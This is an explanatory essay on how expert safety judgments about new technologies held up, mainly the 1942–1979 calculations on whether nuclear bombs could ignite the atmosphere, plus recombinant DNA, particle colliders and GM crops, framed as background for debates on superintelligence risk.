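# New technologies whose expert safety judgments held up, and what they imply for superintelligence

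## What does it mean for a safety judgment to hold up?

A safety judgment is a conclusion by qualified specialists that a technology will not cause a stated harm, or that the risk is acceptably small. Physicists made such a judgment about the first atomic bombs, which some of them had feared might ignite the atmosphere, and later about particle colliders. Biologists made one in the 1970s about joining DNA from different organisms, and scientists have since made one about food from genetically modified crops. The feared disaster has not happened in any of these cases. But experts in the same fields have also called things safe that later killed people, so expert reassurance alone is not enough to establish that a technology is safe.

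These old disputes matter again because of superintelligence, an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers warn that such a system could destroy humanity. Others regard this as another false alarm, a warning of a harm that further evidence shows to be absent or negligible. Both groups look to the earlier cases for support. Some campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so it is important to know when to trust such an agreement.

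### What "safe" means

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the committees that write international technical standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the tolerable level depends on the current values of society. The guide treats the common belief that "safe" means protected from every hazard as a misunderstanding. William Lowrance made a similar point in a 1976 book, quoted in EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk*, that nothing is absolutely free of risk, so there are only degrees of safety. A safety judgment therefore includes both an estimate of the risk and a decision about whether to tolerate it. Specialists are the right people to estimate how likely a harm is, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

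A safety judgment also has to specify which harm it covers. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, asks "safe against what?" and uses bridges as an example. Engineers are traditionally responsible for preventing a bridge's collapse, but not for stopping people from jumping off it or throwing things at the boats below. The atomic bomb is a much starker example. Physicists correctly judged that it would not ignite the atmosphere, but within a month of the first test, two atomic bombs had destroyed two cities.

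### Four alarms

At a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, California, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the heat from their fusion would set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, head of the theory division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, estimated that this was very unlikely. The first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945, and a year later Teller and two colleagues set out the reasoning in a secret report (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024).

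Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, usually copied inside a bacterium. In the early 1970s, the biologists developing the technique began to worry that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. They met in 1975 at Asilomar, California, and concluded that most of the work could continue under containment, which means using physical barriers or deliberately weakened organisms to keep a hazard inside the laboratory.

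Particle colliders smash beams of particles together at close to the speed of light. From about 1999, critics asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and later the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, for example by making a black hole. Physicists replied by pointing to a natural analogue, a process in nature that already produces similar collisions. Cosmic rays, many with far more energy than a collider can supply, have always struck the Moon and the Earth's atmosphere without destroying either (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008).

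A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant into which scientists have inserted genes in the laboratory. Farmers have grown GM crops commercially since the mid-1990s, and consumer and environmental groups have warned that they could harm health and the countryside. Regulators and scientific academies have given assurances of safety, including in the US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). Haspel's *Scientists Say GMO Foods Are Safe, Public Skepticism Remains* (2016) reported that many people remained unconvinced.

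The people who raised the alarm about the bomb and recombinant DNA were doing the work themselves. Teller took his worry to Bethe and other physicists on the project, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The alarm about colliders and GM crops came largely from outside, although two physicists had already examined one of the collider fears in 1983. This difference affects how far an assurance can be trusted. Insiders know the subject and can stop the work, but they usually want it to continue. Outsiders are freer to object but more likely to have misunderstood the physics or the biology. Ord and colleagues suspect that advocates' hope of finding safety and protesters' hope of finding danger both distort risk models.

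### Three claims that all pass for "it is safe"

What the specialists asserted differed a good deal from case to case.

Teller and his co-authors claimed that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. They divided the rate at which hot air loses energy by the rate at which fusion supplies it, and called the ratio the safety factor. (Engineers use the term differently. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice its greatest expected load.) If the ratio stays above 1, the burning dies out, and they found that it did so at every temperature they considered. Such a claim doesn't depend on anyone taking precautions, but a single counterexample would refute it. Ord and colleagues note that when specialists call a disaster impossible, they have shown only that it is impossible if their argument is sound. Here, "argument error" means the chance that the argument is unsound because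 of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic.

Experts judged that the risk from recombinant DNA was low if laboratories followed stated precautions. An accident in a laboratory that ignored the precautions would not strictly refute that judgment, but it would show that the judgment was less useful than it looked. The usefulness of a conditional assurance depends on how likely people are to meet its conditions. For this reason, ISO/IEC requires the writers of standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the use the designer intended.

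The National Academies committee judged GM food by comparison. It found "no substantiated evidence of a difference in risks to human health" between the GM crops then on sale and conventionally bred ones. This finding would hold even if GM and ordinary maize carried the same small risk. Comparison is a respectable way to evaluate a risk, and ISO/IEC allows for it, but it requires a similar, older product whose risk people accept.

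Confusing these claims leads both critics and defenders of a technology to argue badly. A critic who demands proof that GM food can never hurt anyone is asking for proof of a claim the committee did not make. Someone who cites Asilomar to show that gene splicing was harmless all along leaves out the conditions attached to its judgment, though later evidence may justify dropping them.

### Why a good outcome settles so little

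It is tempting to judge all this by results. The air did not burn, so Bethe was right.

A person who says beforehand that a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster is safe will look right nine times in ten, despite being badly wrong about the danger every time. One good result is also weak evidence that the gamble is harmless. If an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the gamble is harmless and that it carries the 10% risk, one good result should raise her confidence that it is harmless from 50% to about 53%. She would need 21 good results in a row for her confidence to pass 90%.

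The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* describes a similar case, in which someone sends a very heavy load across an unreinforced bridge that has an even chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. If only actual results count, the decision was right. Hardly anyone believes this when it is stated so plainly, but people still reason that way. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the habit of rating the same decision more highly when it happens to turn out well. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated it by giving undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles along with their results. The students had all the information the decision maker had, so the results should not have affected how they rated the thinking, but they did. One of the original experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision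 Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the effect again.

The same arithmetic applies to warnings. Somebody who correctly says that a gamble has a 10% chance of disaster will look like an alarmist nine times in ten. But if the disaster would be a hundred times as bad as a delay, a 10% chance is ample reason to delay, even though the delay will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as fairly uncontroversial, for example, that an airline should hold a flight if an engine may have a serious defect. People still dispute whether the warnings about recombinant DNA were reasonable. MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, published a history of Asilomar by Katja Grace to see what it might teach about such risks. Grace concluded that the dangers had been effectively nonexistent, and that experts disagree about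 whether the scientists should have known this at the time.

A safety judgment can be correct even when the argument for it is flawed. RHIC had been running for five years without harm when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument that had cleared it. The argument relied on the Earth's survival. But even if the feared kind of disaster were destroying some planets, anyone considering the question would be living on a planet that had escaped, and would see much the same reassuring history. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and still found the risk to be tiny. The original conclusion was right, but the published reason for believing it was incomplete, and the collider's clean record did not reveal the gap.

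### Testing a judgment after the fact

A safety judgment has held up if the harm that experts ruled out has not appeared and later tests support their reasoning. Before crediting them with more than luck, one should also check that they claimed no more than their evidence supported.

It is easy to tell whether the atmosphere has caught fire. A slow or scattered harm is much harder to detect, because somebody has to look for it in enough people and for long enough. The National Academies committee acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects on health and the environment are inherently difficult to detect. How strongly an absence of reported illness supports a judgment of safety therefore depends on how good the search was. Tegmark and Bostrom found a different problem with harms that would kill every observer. Nobody could ever record a failure, so the record would be clean even if the risk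 were high.

Support for the reasons behind a judgment is stronger evidence, because luck can hardly produce it. Before Trinity, nobody had measured the cross section for two nitrogen nuclei, which is a measure, in units of area, of how likely they are to react when they meet. In the 1946 report, Teller and his colleagues based their value on the full geometrical size of the nucleus, a conservative assumption meant to overstate the danger so that a reassuring result would be stronger. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure such reactions. The experimenters, who for security reasons did not know the purpose of the measurements, found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. In Wiescher and Langanke's view, these measurements confirmed the theory. The measurements could instead have shown that fusion was more likely than assumed, and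 they would have been just as informative if no bomb had ever exploded.

The reasons behind a safety judgment can also fail before any harm appears. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 after hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to these seals after earlier flights, but officials took the safe return of those flights as a sign that the damage was acceptable. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, compared this in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. The designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant that they did not understand the joint, and the case for safety had already failed while the shuttle was still returning safely.

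Careful judgments most often become careless when people lose track of their scope, usually in retelling them. Teller and his co-authors wrote that a bomb could not heat the air to the dangerous temperatures unless it was one of those that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration". They had a further argument for larger weapons. Still, hydrogen bombs hundreds of times as powerful as the Trinity device arrived within a decade, and Trinity's success could not by itself show that they would not ignite the atmosphere.

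The evidence on GM crops is limited in the same way. The National Academies committee had data mostly on herbicide and insect resistance in maize, soybean and cotton, and only a few countries had grown these crops for long. The committee declined to make sweeping statements about genetic engineering as a whole because other traits, such as altered nutritional content, would probably have different effects. Haspel wrote on the day the study came out that the crops "have no adverse environmental impacts", but the committee had said that it found no conclusive evidence of cause and effect, and that long-term environmental changes were often too complex for a definite answer.

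## How did physicists calculate that a bomb would not ignite the air?

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), which Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in August 1946, is the fullest early account of the calculation. It stayed secret until 1979. The report shows what the argument was and how much it depended on guesses, but because it came after the Trinity test, it doesn't establish how confident anyone was beforehand.

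Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked whether air heated by a nuclear explosion would go out as wet wood does, by losing heat faster than the reaction supplies it. They compared the energy gained from fusion with the energy lost to radiation at a range of temperatures.

### Why nitrogen was the worry

Fusion joins two atomic nuclei. The force that binds them acts only when they almost touch, but they repel each other at much greater distances because both carry a positive electric charge. The energy needed to overcome this repulsion, called the Coulomb barrier, grows with the product of the two charges, which is 1 for a pair of hydrogen nuclei and 49 for a pair of nitrogen nuclei. Nuclei in a hotter gas collide with more energy, which helps them overcome the barrier. They can also "tunnel" through it when they lack the energy to climb it, but the chance of this drops very steeply as their energy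 falls, at a rate George Gamow worked out in 1928.

Nuclear physicists measure these energies in millions of electronvolts (MeV). Burning one carbon atom releases about 4 electronvolts, while the barrier between two nitrogen nuclei is 8 to 9 million. Physicists also state very high temperatures in MeV, since temperature reflects the typical energy of the particles in a gas. A temperature of 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees.

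Air is mostly nitrogen, almost all of it nitrogen-14, whose nucleus has seven protons and seven neutrons. Oxygen and argon make up nearly all the rest, but their nuclei are more stable and would yield comparatively little energy. When two nitrogen-14 nuclei fuse, their protons and neutrons can regroup in several ways. Wiescher and Langanke explain that the most energetic reaction that could heat the air effectively produces a magnesium-24 nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which fly apart with up to 17.7 MeV between them. The two nitrogen nuclei can also merge into a single silicon nucleus and release more energy, but this happens rarely, and the energy leaves as a gamma ray that barely heats the nearby air.

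Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also considered hydrogen. Ordinary air contains little of it, but a bomb exploded over the sea could raise large clouds of steam. Hydrogen nuclei have a low barrier, so they react with nitrogen at lower energies. But one of the two reactions that might have mattered needs nitrogen-15, which makes up less than half a percent of natural nitrogen. They judged that hydrogen could not add significantly to the danger they had already assumed. They reached the same conclusion about fragments from one fusion hitting fresh nitrogen before slowing down.

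### How fast the air could gain energy

Gamow and Teller had published a method in 1938 for calculating how fast nuclear reactions release energy inside stars. Applied to air, it gives the energy that each nitrogen nucleus gains per second:

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. σ is the cross section, and v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds in a gas at the chosen temperature. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

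Everything in this formula was well known except the cross section. The physicists used the geometrical value, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which amounts to assuming that every pair of nuclei that touch will react. They also assumed that every reaction releases the full 17.7 MeV, although many would release less.

They had some reason to think 2 barns was an overestimate. Experimenters had already fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen and measured reaction cross sections of only about an eighth of a barn, even at the energies where nitrogen reacted most readily. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher calls the 2-barn estimate crude but most likely a reliable upper limit.

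"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates the energy gain in two ways. The more pessimistic version sets the reaction cross section at 2 barns at every energy, as if there were no electrical barrier between nuclei. The energy gain is then about 420,000 MeV per second for each nucleus at a temperature of 1 MeV, and it rises with the square root of the temperature. At 10 MeV it is about 1.3 million MeV per second, enough to use up all the nitrogen in under ten millionths of a second. In the less pessimistic version, the cross section reaches 2 barns only for collisions energetic enough to clear the barrier, and below that energy it shrinks according to Gamow's tunnelling formula.

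Ignoring the barrier makes little difference at 10 MeV, because most collisions clear it anyway. But at 50 million degrees, a temperature found inside a real bomb, Gamow's formula lowers the rate of nitrogen fusion by roughly a hundred powers of ten. Assuming no barrier is therefore unrealistic for air at such temperatures, but if the air fails to burn even under that assumption, errors in the tunnelling formula cannot overturn the result.

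### How fast it would lose energy

The energy from fusion first goes into the motion of the alpha particle and the magnesium nucleus, which pass it to other nuclei by colliding with them. Nuclei pass energy to electrons much more slowly, because an electron is about 25,000 times lighter than a nitrogen nucleus and so gains little from each collision. Once the electrons are hot, they lose energy quickly by giving off X-rays, called bremsstrahlung, each time they swerve past a nucleus. Hot air is very transparent to these X-rays, so they carry their energy out of the burning region.

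Here too, the physicists made assumptions that overstated the danger. They assumed that the fusion fragments gave up all their energy on the spot, and that all of it went to the nuclei before any reached the electrons. Both assumptions make the nuclei hotter than they would really be.

Physicists had firmer experimental evidence for the energy losses than for the energy gains. According to Wiescher, physicists at the University of Notre Dame secretly ran an 8-million-volt accelerator during the war to study how electrons and radiation interact with matter. Their results confirmed the energy losses estimated by Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago.

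A fireball loses energy as its X-rays escape. A large enough fireball would trap them, as a star does, but it still could not stay hot enough to keep nitrogen fusing. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" explains that the energy needed to fill a volume with radiation rises with the fourth power of the temperature, and at these temperatures it far exceeds what nitrogen can supply. If all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air fused and all the energy stayed there as trapped radiation, the temperature would reach only about 17 million degrees. That is nearly 7,000 times lower than 10 MeV and far too cool for fusion to continue.

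### The safety factor and its low point

The safety factor, loss divided by gain, is highest in relatively cool air, where losses are thousands of times the gains because hardly any nuclei get past the barrier. As the temperature rises, more nuclei get past it and the gain increases steeply.

The loss rises more slowly because it depends on the temperature of the electrons, which falls further and further behind that of the nuclei. Fast electrons are harder to heat, since they spend less time near each nucleus they pass. When the nuclei are at 10 MeV, the electrons have reached only about 0.4 MeV. The safety factor therefore keeps falling, to a low of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. The paper's abstract calls this fall "disquieting".

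The factor of 1.6 would be a thin margin for a real bomb, but it was calculated for 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees. *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the US government handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, gives the maximum temperature inside a fission weapon as several tens of millions of degrees, thousands of times lower. The calculation behind the 1.6 also overstates the gain in several ways. At temperatures a bomb can produce, the tunnelling formula predicts practically no heat-driven fusion of nitrogen.

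At the worst temperature, the balance of energy gain and loss alone ruled out ignition by less than a factor of two, and that calculation used a cross section that nobody had measured. The physicists wrote that better measurements were desirable, even though temperatures approaching 10 MeV seemed hardly possible. They also found a second argument against ignition, based on how much air a bomb would have to heat.

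### How large a bomb would it take?

A very small pocket of hot air cannot sustain a reaction, because the alpha particles escape before they have transferred their energy to it. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* estimated that an alpha particle would travel about 57 metres through the hot air, so it took a sphere of that radius as the smallest volume a bomb would have to heat.

Such a sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the nuclei have an average energy of one and a half times that, or 15 MeV each, for a total of 6 × 10³² MeV. Heating the electrons to 0.4 MeV takes roughly a third as much energy. Together they require about 8 × 10³² MeV, equivalent to about 30,000 megatons of TNT.

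A kilogram of plutonium or uranium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every atom in it splits. Producing the required energy would therefore take the complete fission of about one and a half million kilograms. Trinity released the energy of about 20,000 tons of TNT, which corresponds to the fission of roughly one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of more than a million. No plausible correction to the estimate of Trinity's yield would close that gap.

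Even that comparison overstates how much a bomb could heat the sphere, because it assumes that all of the bomb's energy does so. A fission bomb turns most of its energy into radiation, and the physicists estimated that at most 1% would be available to produce such a temperature. This raises the required mass to about 150 million kilograms.

The report also considers two less reassuring cases. One is the hydrogen bomb, which Teller was already promoting. It burns deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that emits X-rays weakly because its nuclear charge is small. Less energy would be lost to radiation inside the weapon, so the 1% limit might not apply. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of 1961, released 50 megatons. Even if all that energy had heated the sphere, the bomb would have been about 600 times too weak to ignite the air.

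In the other case, the two nitrogen nuclei regroup into oxygen and carbon and release no alpha particle. These heavier fragments carry more charge and stop sooner, so a sphere only 7 metres in radius might be enough. Its volume is about 1,400 cubic metres, which is probably the source of the 1,000 cubic metres in the report's abstract. A sphere that small needs over 500 times less energy, or between 50 and 60 megatons. The largest hydrogen bombs could supply that much, but only if they put all their energy into a small ball of air without losing any to radiation, which no real weapon can do. The reaction also releases less energy, about 10.5 MeV instead of 17.7, which raises the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7. In this case, safety therefore depends mainly on the air losing energy faster than the reaction supplies it, and much less on the limited size of bombs.

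The same is true of water, which became a worry when the US Navy prepared to explode a bomb underwater at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the tests, promised in a speech that the bomb would not "start a chain-reaction in the water converting it all to gas". Wiescher writes that the safety factor falls at higher density as well as at higher temperature, but the effect of density seems doubtful, at least for the main terms in the calculation. Fusion and X-ray emission both require two particles to meet, so compressing a material speeds up both equally and leaves their ratio unchanged.

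Density does change the size of the region that has to be heated. In a material a thousand times as dense as air, particles stop in a thousandth of the distance, and the energy needed falls by a factor of a million. If water were as good a fuel as the report assumed nitrogen to be, heating a large enough region to 10 MeV would take the energy released by fissioning a kilogram or two of plutonium, which an underwater bomb could supply. The oceans are safe because the nuclei in water are poor fuel. Wiescher points out that the reaction between hydrogen and oxygen nuclei yields little energy and is extremely unlikely.

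### Compton scattering and the authors' doubts

The last argument applies to a fireball large enough to burn. In a small one, the X-rays escape without hitting anything. In the hot air described in the report, an X-ray travels some tens of metres before it meets an electron, so in a sphere 57 metres in radius many X-rays will hit electrons before escaping. These collisions are called Compton scattering. In cold matter, the X-ray usually gives energy to the electron, but here the electrons are so hot that the X-ray gains energy instead.

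Every such collision cools the electrons, which then draw more energy from the nuclei. The loss increases as the burning region grows, while the gain per nucleus stays the same. A bomb big enough to heat the necessary volume would therefore create the conditions for this additional loss. The physicists found that the loss would become important after the burning had spread a distance small compared with the depth of the atmosphere. They concluded in the abstract, reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that the effect "will make a chain reaction in air impossible".

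They were less categorical elsewhere. In the first sentence of the same abstract, they wrote only that no self-propagating chain of reactions is "likely" to start. In their closing paragraphs they called it "unreasonable to expect" that nitrogen burning could spread, and they allowed a distant possibility that a more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. They had analysed a hot sphere and a flat, steadily advancing front, and had not ruled out other possibilities. That was a reasonable concern, since in 1954 an overlooked reaction made the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb far more powerful than its designers expected.

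They also warned that a fire that went out might still do terrible damage. If the burning stopped within a few hundred metres, they wrote, the shock and the radioactive contamination "might become catastrophic on a world-wide scale". This is plausible, since fusing all the nitrogen within 300 metres would release about 1.5 million megatons. The Compton argument offers less protection against this smaller disaster than against the burning of the whole atmosphere, because it applies only as the fireball grows. The main protection is that ordinary X-ray losses already exceed the energy gain before the burning can begin.

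The report ends by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments made further work "highly desirable".

### What later work found

Oak Ridge built a cyclotron to measure the nitrogen cross section. It began running in 1952 with the physicist Alexander Zucker in charge. He and his colleagues could fire nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen and count the reactions directly.

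Wiescher writes that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimates, while Wiescher and Langanke report a result lower than assumed. The two accounts are consistent if the assumed 2 barns is treated as a ceiling, as intended. Later measurements suggest that the real cross section is no more than about 1 barn. Because the gain is proportional to the cross section, that correction alone would double the lowest safety factor, from 1.6 to about 3.2.

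The measurements came too late to be much of a safeguard. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen bomb, Ivy Mike, in 1952, the same year that the cyclotron started up, so the bomb's designers could have had little experimental data on the reaction that LA-602 had singled out.

In 1975 a radiation physicist, H. C. Dudley, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nuclear tests might still set off the "ultimate catastrophe", and asked for someone to repeat the old calculations on a modern computer. Other physicists, including Bethe, were scathing. But his request seems to have prompted Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to check the theory in a study published in *Physical Review A* in 1979. Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so the review was not entirely independent, but unlike the 1946 report, it appeared in an open journal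 where any physicist could look for mistakes.

Weaver and Wood worked out what conditions any self-spreading nuclear explosion would need in an atmosphere or an ocean, rather than asking whether a particular bomb could ignite the air. They covered both a burning region that traps its radiation, so that matter and radiation reach similar temperatures, and one that lets the radiation escape, where the matter stays much hotter than the radiation. This answered much of the earlier authors' worry about some other mode of burning. Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could sustain such an explosion under any circumstances.

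They also calculated how different the Earth would have to be for a bomb to ignite it. The most promising fuel is the deuterium in seawater, whose nuclei carry a single charge and fuse far more easily than nitrogen. About one in 6,000 hydrogen atoms in the ocean is deuterium, which is too few to sustain a reaction however large the initial explosion. If the proportion were twenty times higher, or one in 300, the ocean could sustain one, but igniting it would take about 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever detonated.

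## How sure were the physicists before the first nuclear test?

By July 1945, the physicists who had worked on the problem were almost certainly confident that Trinity would not set fire to the air. It is harder to say how confident they were, because little written evidence survives from before the test. LA-602 came thirteen months after Trinity, and most of the other evidence consists of recollections from years or decades later.

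Before the Trinity test, physicists calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but the detailed version that anyone can now read, LA-602, came afterwards. Popular accounts get this order wrong. Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) places LA-602 six months before Trinity. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said that physicists did the calculations only after the test.

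### Berkeley in the summer of 1942

In July 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Bethe, Teller, Konopinski and Robert Serber among them. In *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992), Serber recalled that the group thought the fission bomb was more or less settled and turned to Teller's idea for a hydrogen bomb, the "Super". Teller would arrive each morning with a bright idea, and by the next day Bethe would have shown it was wrong.

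The worry about the atmosphere grew out of the Super, a proposed bomb in which Teller hoped the heat of a fission bomb would ignite a vessel of deuterium. This raised the question of what the same heat would do to nitrogen in the air. In a 1991 interview with Scientific American, Bethe said that Oppenheimer called igniting the atmosphere "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out how easily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller accepted this very quickly, and that Oppenheimer did too when he got back. Serber remembered it as "a question only for a few hours". In a retelling by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bethe comes back after just one hour saying "rubbish".

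Accounts also differ on how Oppenheimer contacted Compton. Serber remembered a telephone call, while Wiescher and Langanke describe a train journey, after which Compton drove Oppenheimer to his lakeside holiday home in Michigan. Both may be right, since according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Oppenheimer telephoned first to say he was coming. Nautilus dates the trip to July 1943, but that doesn't fit Bethe's recollection that he settled the question at Berkeley while Oppenheimer was away.

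In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer decided they needed further experiments to rule out a runaway reaction. Compton was much more cautious than Bethe, but Bethe said Compton never saw the calculations that had reassured everyone else. Compton's lasting alarm is therefore better evidence of what Oppenheimer feared on the day they met than of what the physicists believed by 1945.

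### What they knew by July 1945

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski to treat more thoroughly. Historians cite a report that the two men apparently wrote in 1943, but they have not seen it, so they cannot check how closely it matched LA-602. Serber recalls in his memoir that Bethe made two arguments against the Super at the Berkeley meeting that later appeared in LA-602, one about the energy needed to fill a space with radiation and the other about Compton scattering. In Serber's account, Bethe applied them to deuterium rather than air, but it seems likely that three years before Trinity the physicists already had the main reasons for expecting a fire to go out.

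The physicists had no measured cross section for nitrogen, so Wiescher and Langanke conclude that ignition "could not be deemed impossible" before the test. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) gave a reason to think this gap mattered less than their conclusion suggests. He estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air to only about a million degrees, because its heavy inert parts keep the air far cooler than the core. At that temperature, nuclei collide with less energy than physicists normally used in the laboratory, and experiments had always confirmed the theory of how reaction rates fall at low energies. The greatest danger was an undiscovered resonance, an energy at which two nuclei react unusually readily, but Bethe wrote that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten too slow for ignition.

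This argument requires a roughly correct estimate of the temperature, though not a measured cross section. Before Trinity, nobody had tested such an estimate by exploding a bomb.

Teller emphasized this uncertainty more. In October 1945 he wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of the Super igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the physicists' conclusions had then depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Of the surviving admissions of doubt by people who worked on the calculation, this one was made closest to the test. But Teller was promoting the Super, and exaggerating the earlier uncertainty would have made his new assurance sound stronger. He also didn't say how large he thought the earlier risk had been.

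### The bets and the flash

Shortly before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. In another version of the story, the bet was on whether it would destroy New Mexico or the world. Bethe said that Fermi didn't believe the atmosphere could catch fire and was trying to relieve the tension.

Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, gave a darker account in his 2017 book *The Doomsday Machine*. *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018), a blog post about the book, quotes him as saying that Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. Ellsberg also cites a source in which Fermi says that ignition would be a miracle and puts the chance of a miracle at "about ten percent". Matheny repeated the 10% as one account of what Fermi believed. Fermi's remark sounds more like another joke, since people don't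 usually call something a miracle if they expect it one time in ten.

When the bomb exploded, James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the project for the government, saw a flash much brighter and longer than he had expected. His first thought was that the burning of the atmosphere, which people had joked about a few minutes earlier, "had actually occurred". Bethe said the idea never entered his mind. He was afraid that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. Conant's fright shows that a well-informed colleague had not entirely dismissed the danger, but Bethe knew the calculation far better.

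David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in his 1946–47 history, quoted in Nautilus, that "science and common sense" assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere. Decades later he told Ellsberg that before the first explosions, the physicists had never confirmed by calculation that the chance was zero. The two statements are compatible if "impossibility" meant a risk too small to worry about, but Hawkins wrote the first when he already knew that the explosions had not ignited the atmosphere.

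*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints a comment by the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein. He doesn't accept all of Ellsberg's argument, but he agrees that in 1945 the physicists could not dismiss the question as easily as Bethe later suggested. He suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down the lingering concern. His view is probably the best reading of the evidence. The specialists thought ignition extremely unlikely, but some allowed that they might have missed something.

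### "Three in a million"

The best-known number in this story comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Buck as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". She added that calculation had put the chance slightly lower. Scientific American later misreported the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

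There are good reasons to distrust the number. Buck paraphrased Compton when she reported it, and Bethe thought she had completely misunderstood him. Nautilus points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

The known calculation also could not have produced such a figure, because its result is a safety factor, not a probability. To turn that into odds, someone would have had to estimate how likely the safety factor was to be badly wrong, and none of these accounts describes anyone doing so. If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, it was not especially cautious. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so a risk at that limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

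H. C. Dudley cited the figure in his 1975 warning about nuclear tests. Bethe replied in the same journal the next year that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Roger Batzel, director of Lawrence Livermore, told the government that even bombs of unrealistically high yield could not cause ignition, and mocked Dudley's ideas about "aether energy". Dudley conceded some points but suggested that ordinary hydrogen might fuse in the oceans. The journal's editor rejected this too and closed the correspondence.

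Bethe was right that the air could not burn, but the physicists could reasonably have assigned a small probability to something that later proved impossible. Odds of three in a million, if anyone really gave them, would describe how sure they were. Bethe had sounded less certain soon after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely".

Ellsberg revived the figure in 2017 and argued that the experimenters would have put the risk higher because they knew the calculation might contain a mistake. Some AI researchers now use the term "Compton constant" for an estimated probability of losing control of a superintelligence.

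### Bridgman's objection

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist known for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe in early 1946, a few months before the underwater test at Bikini Atoll. He said that even the best human intellect could not imagine everything that might happen "when we push far into new territory", and that to an outsider the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak.

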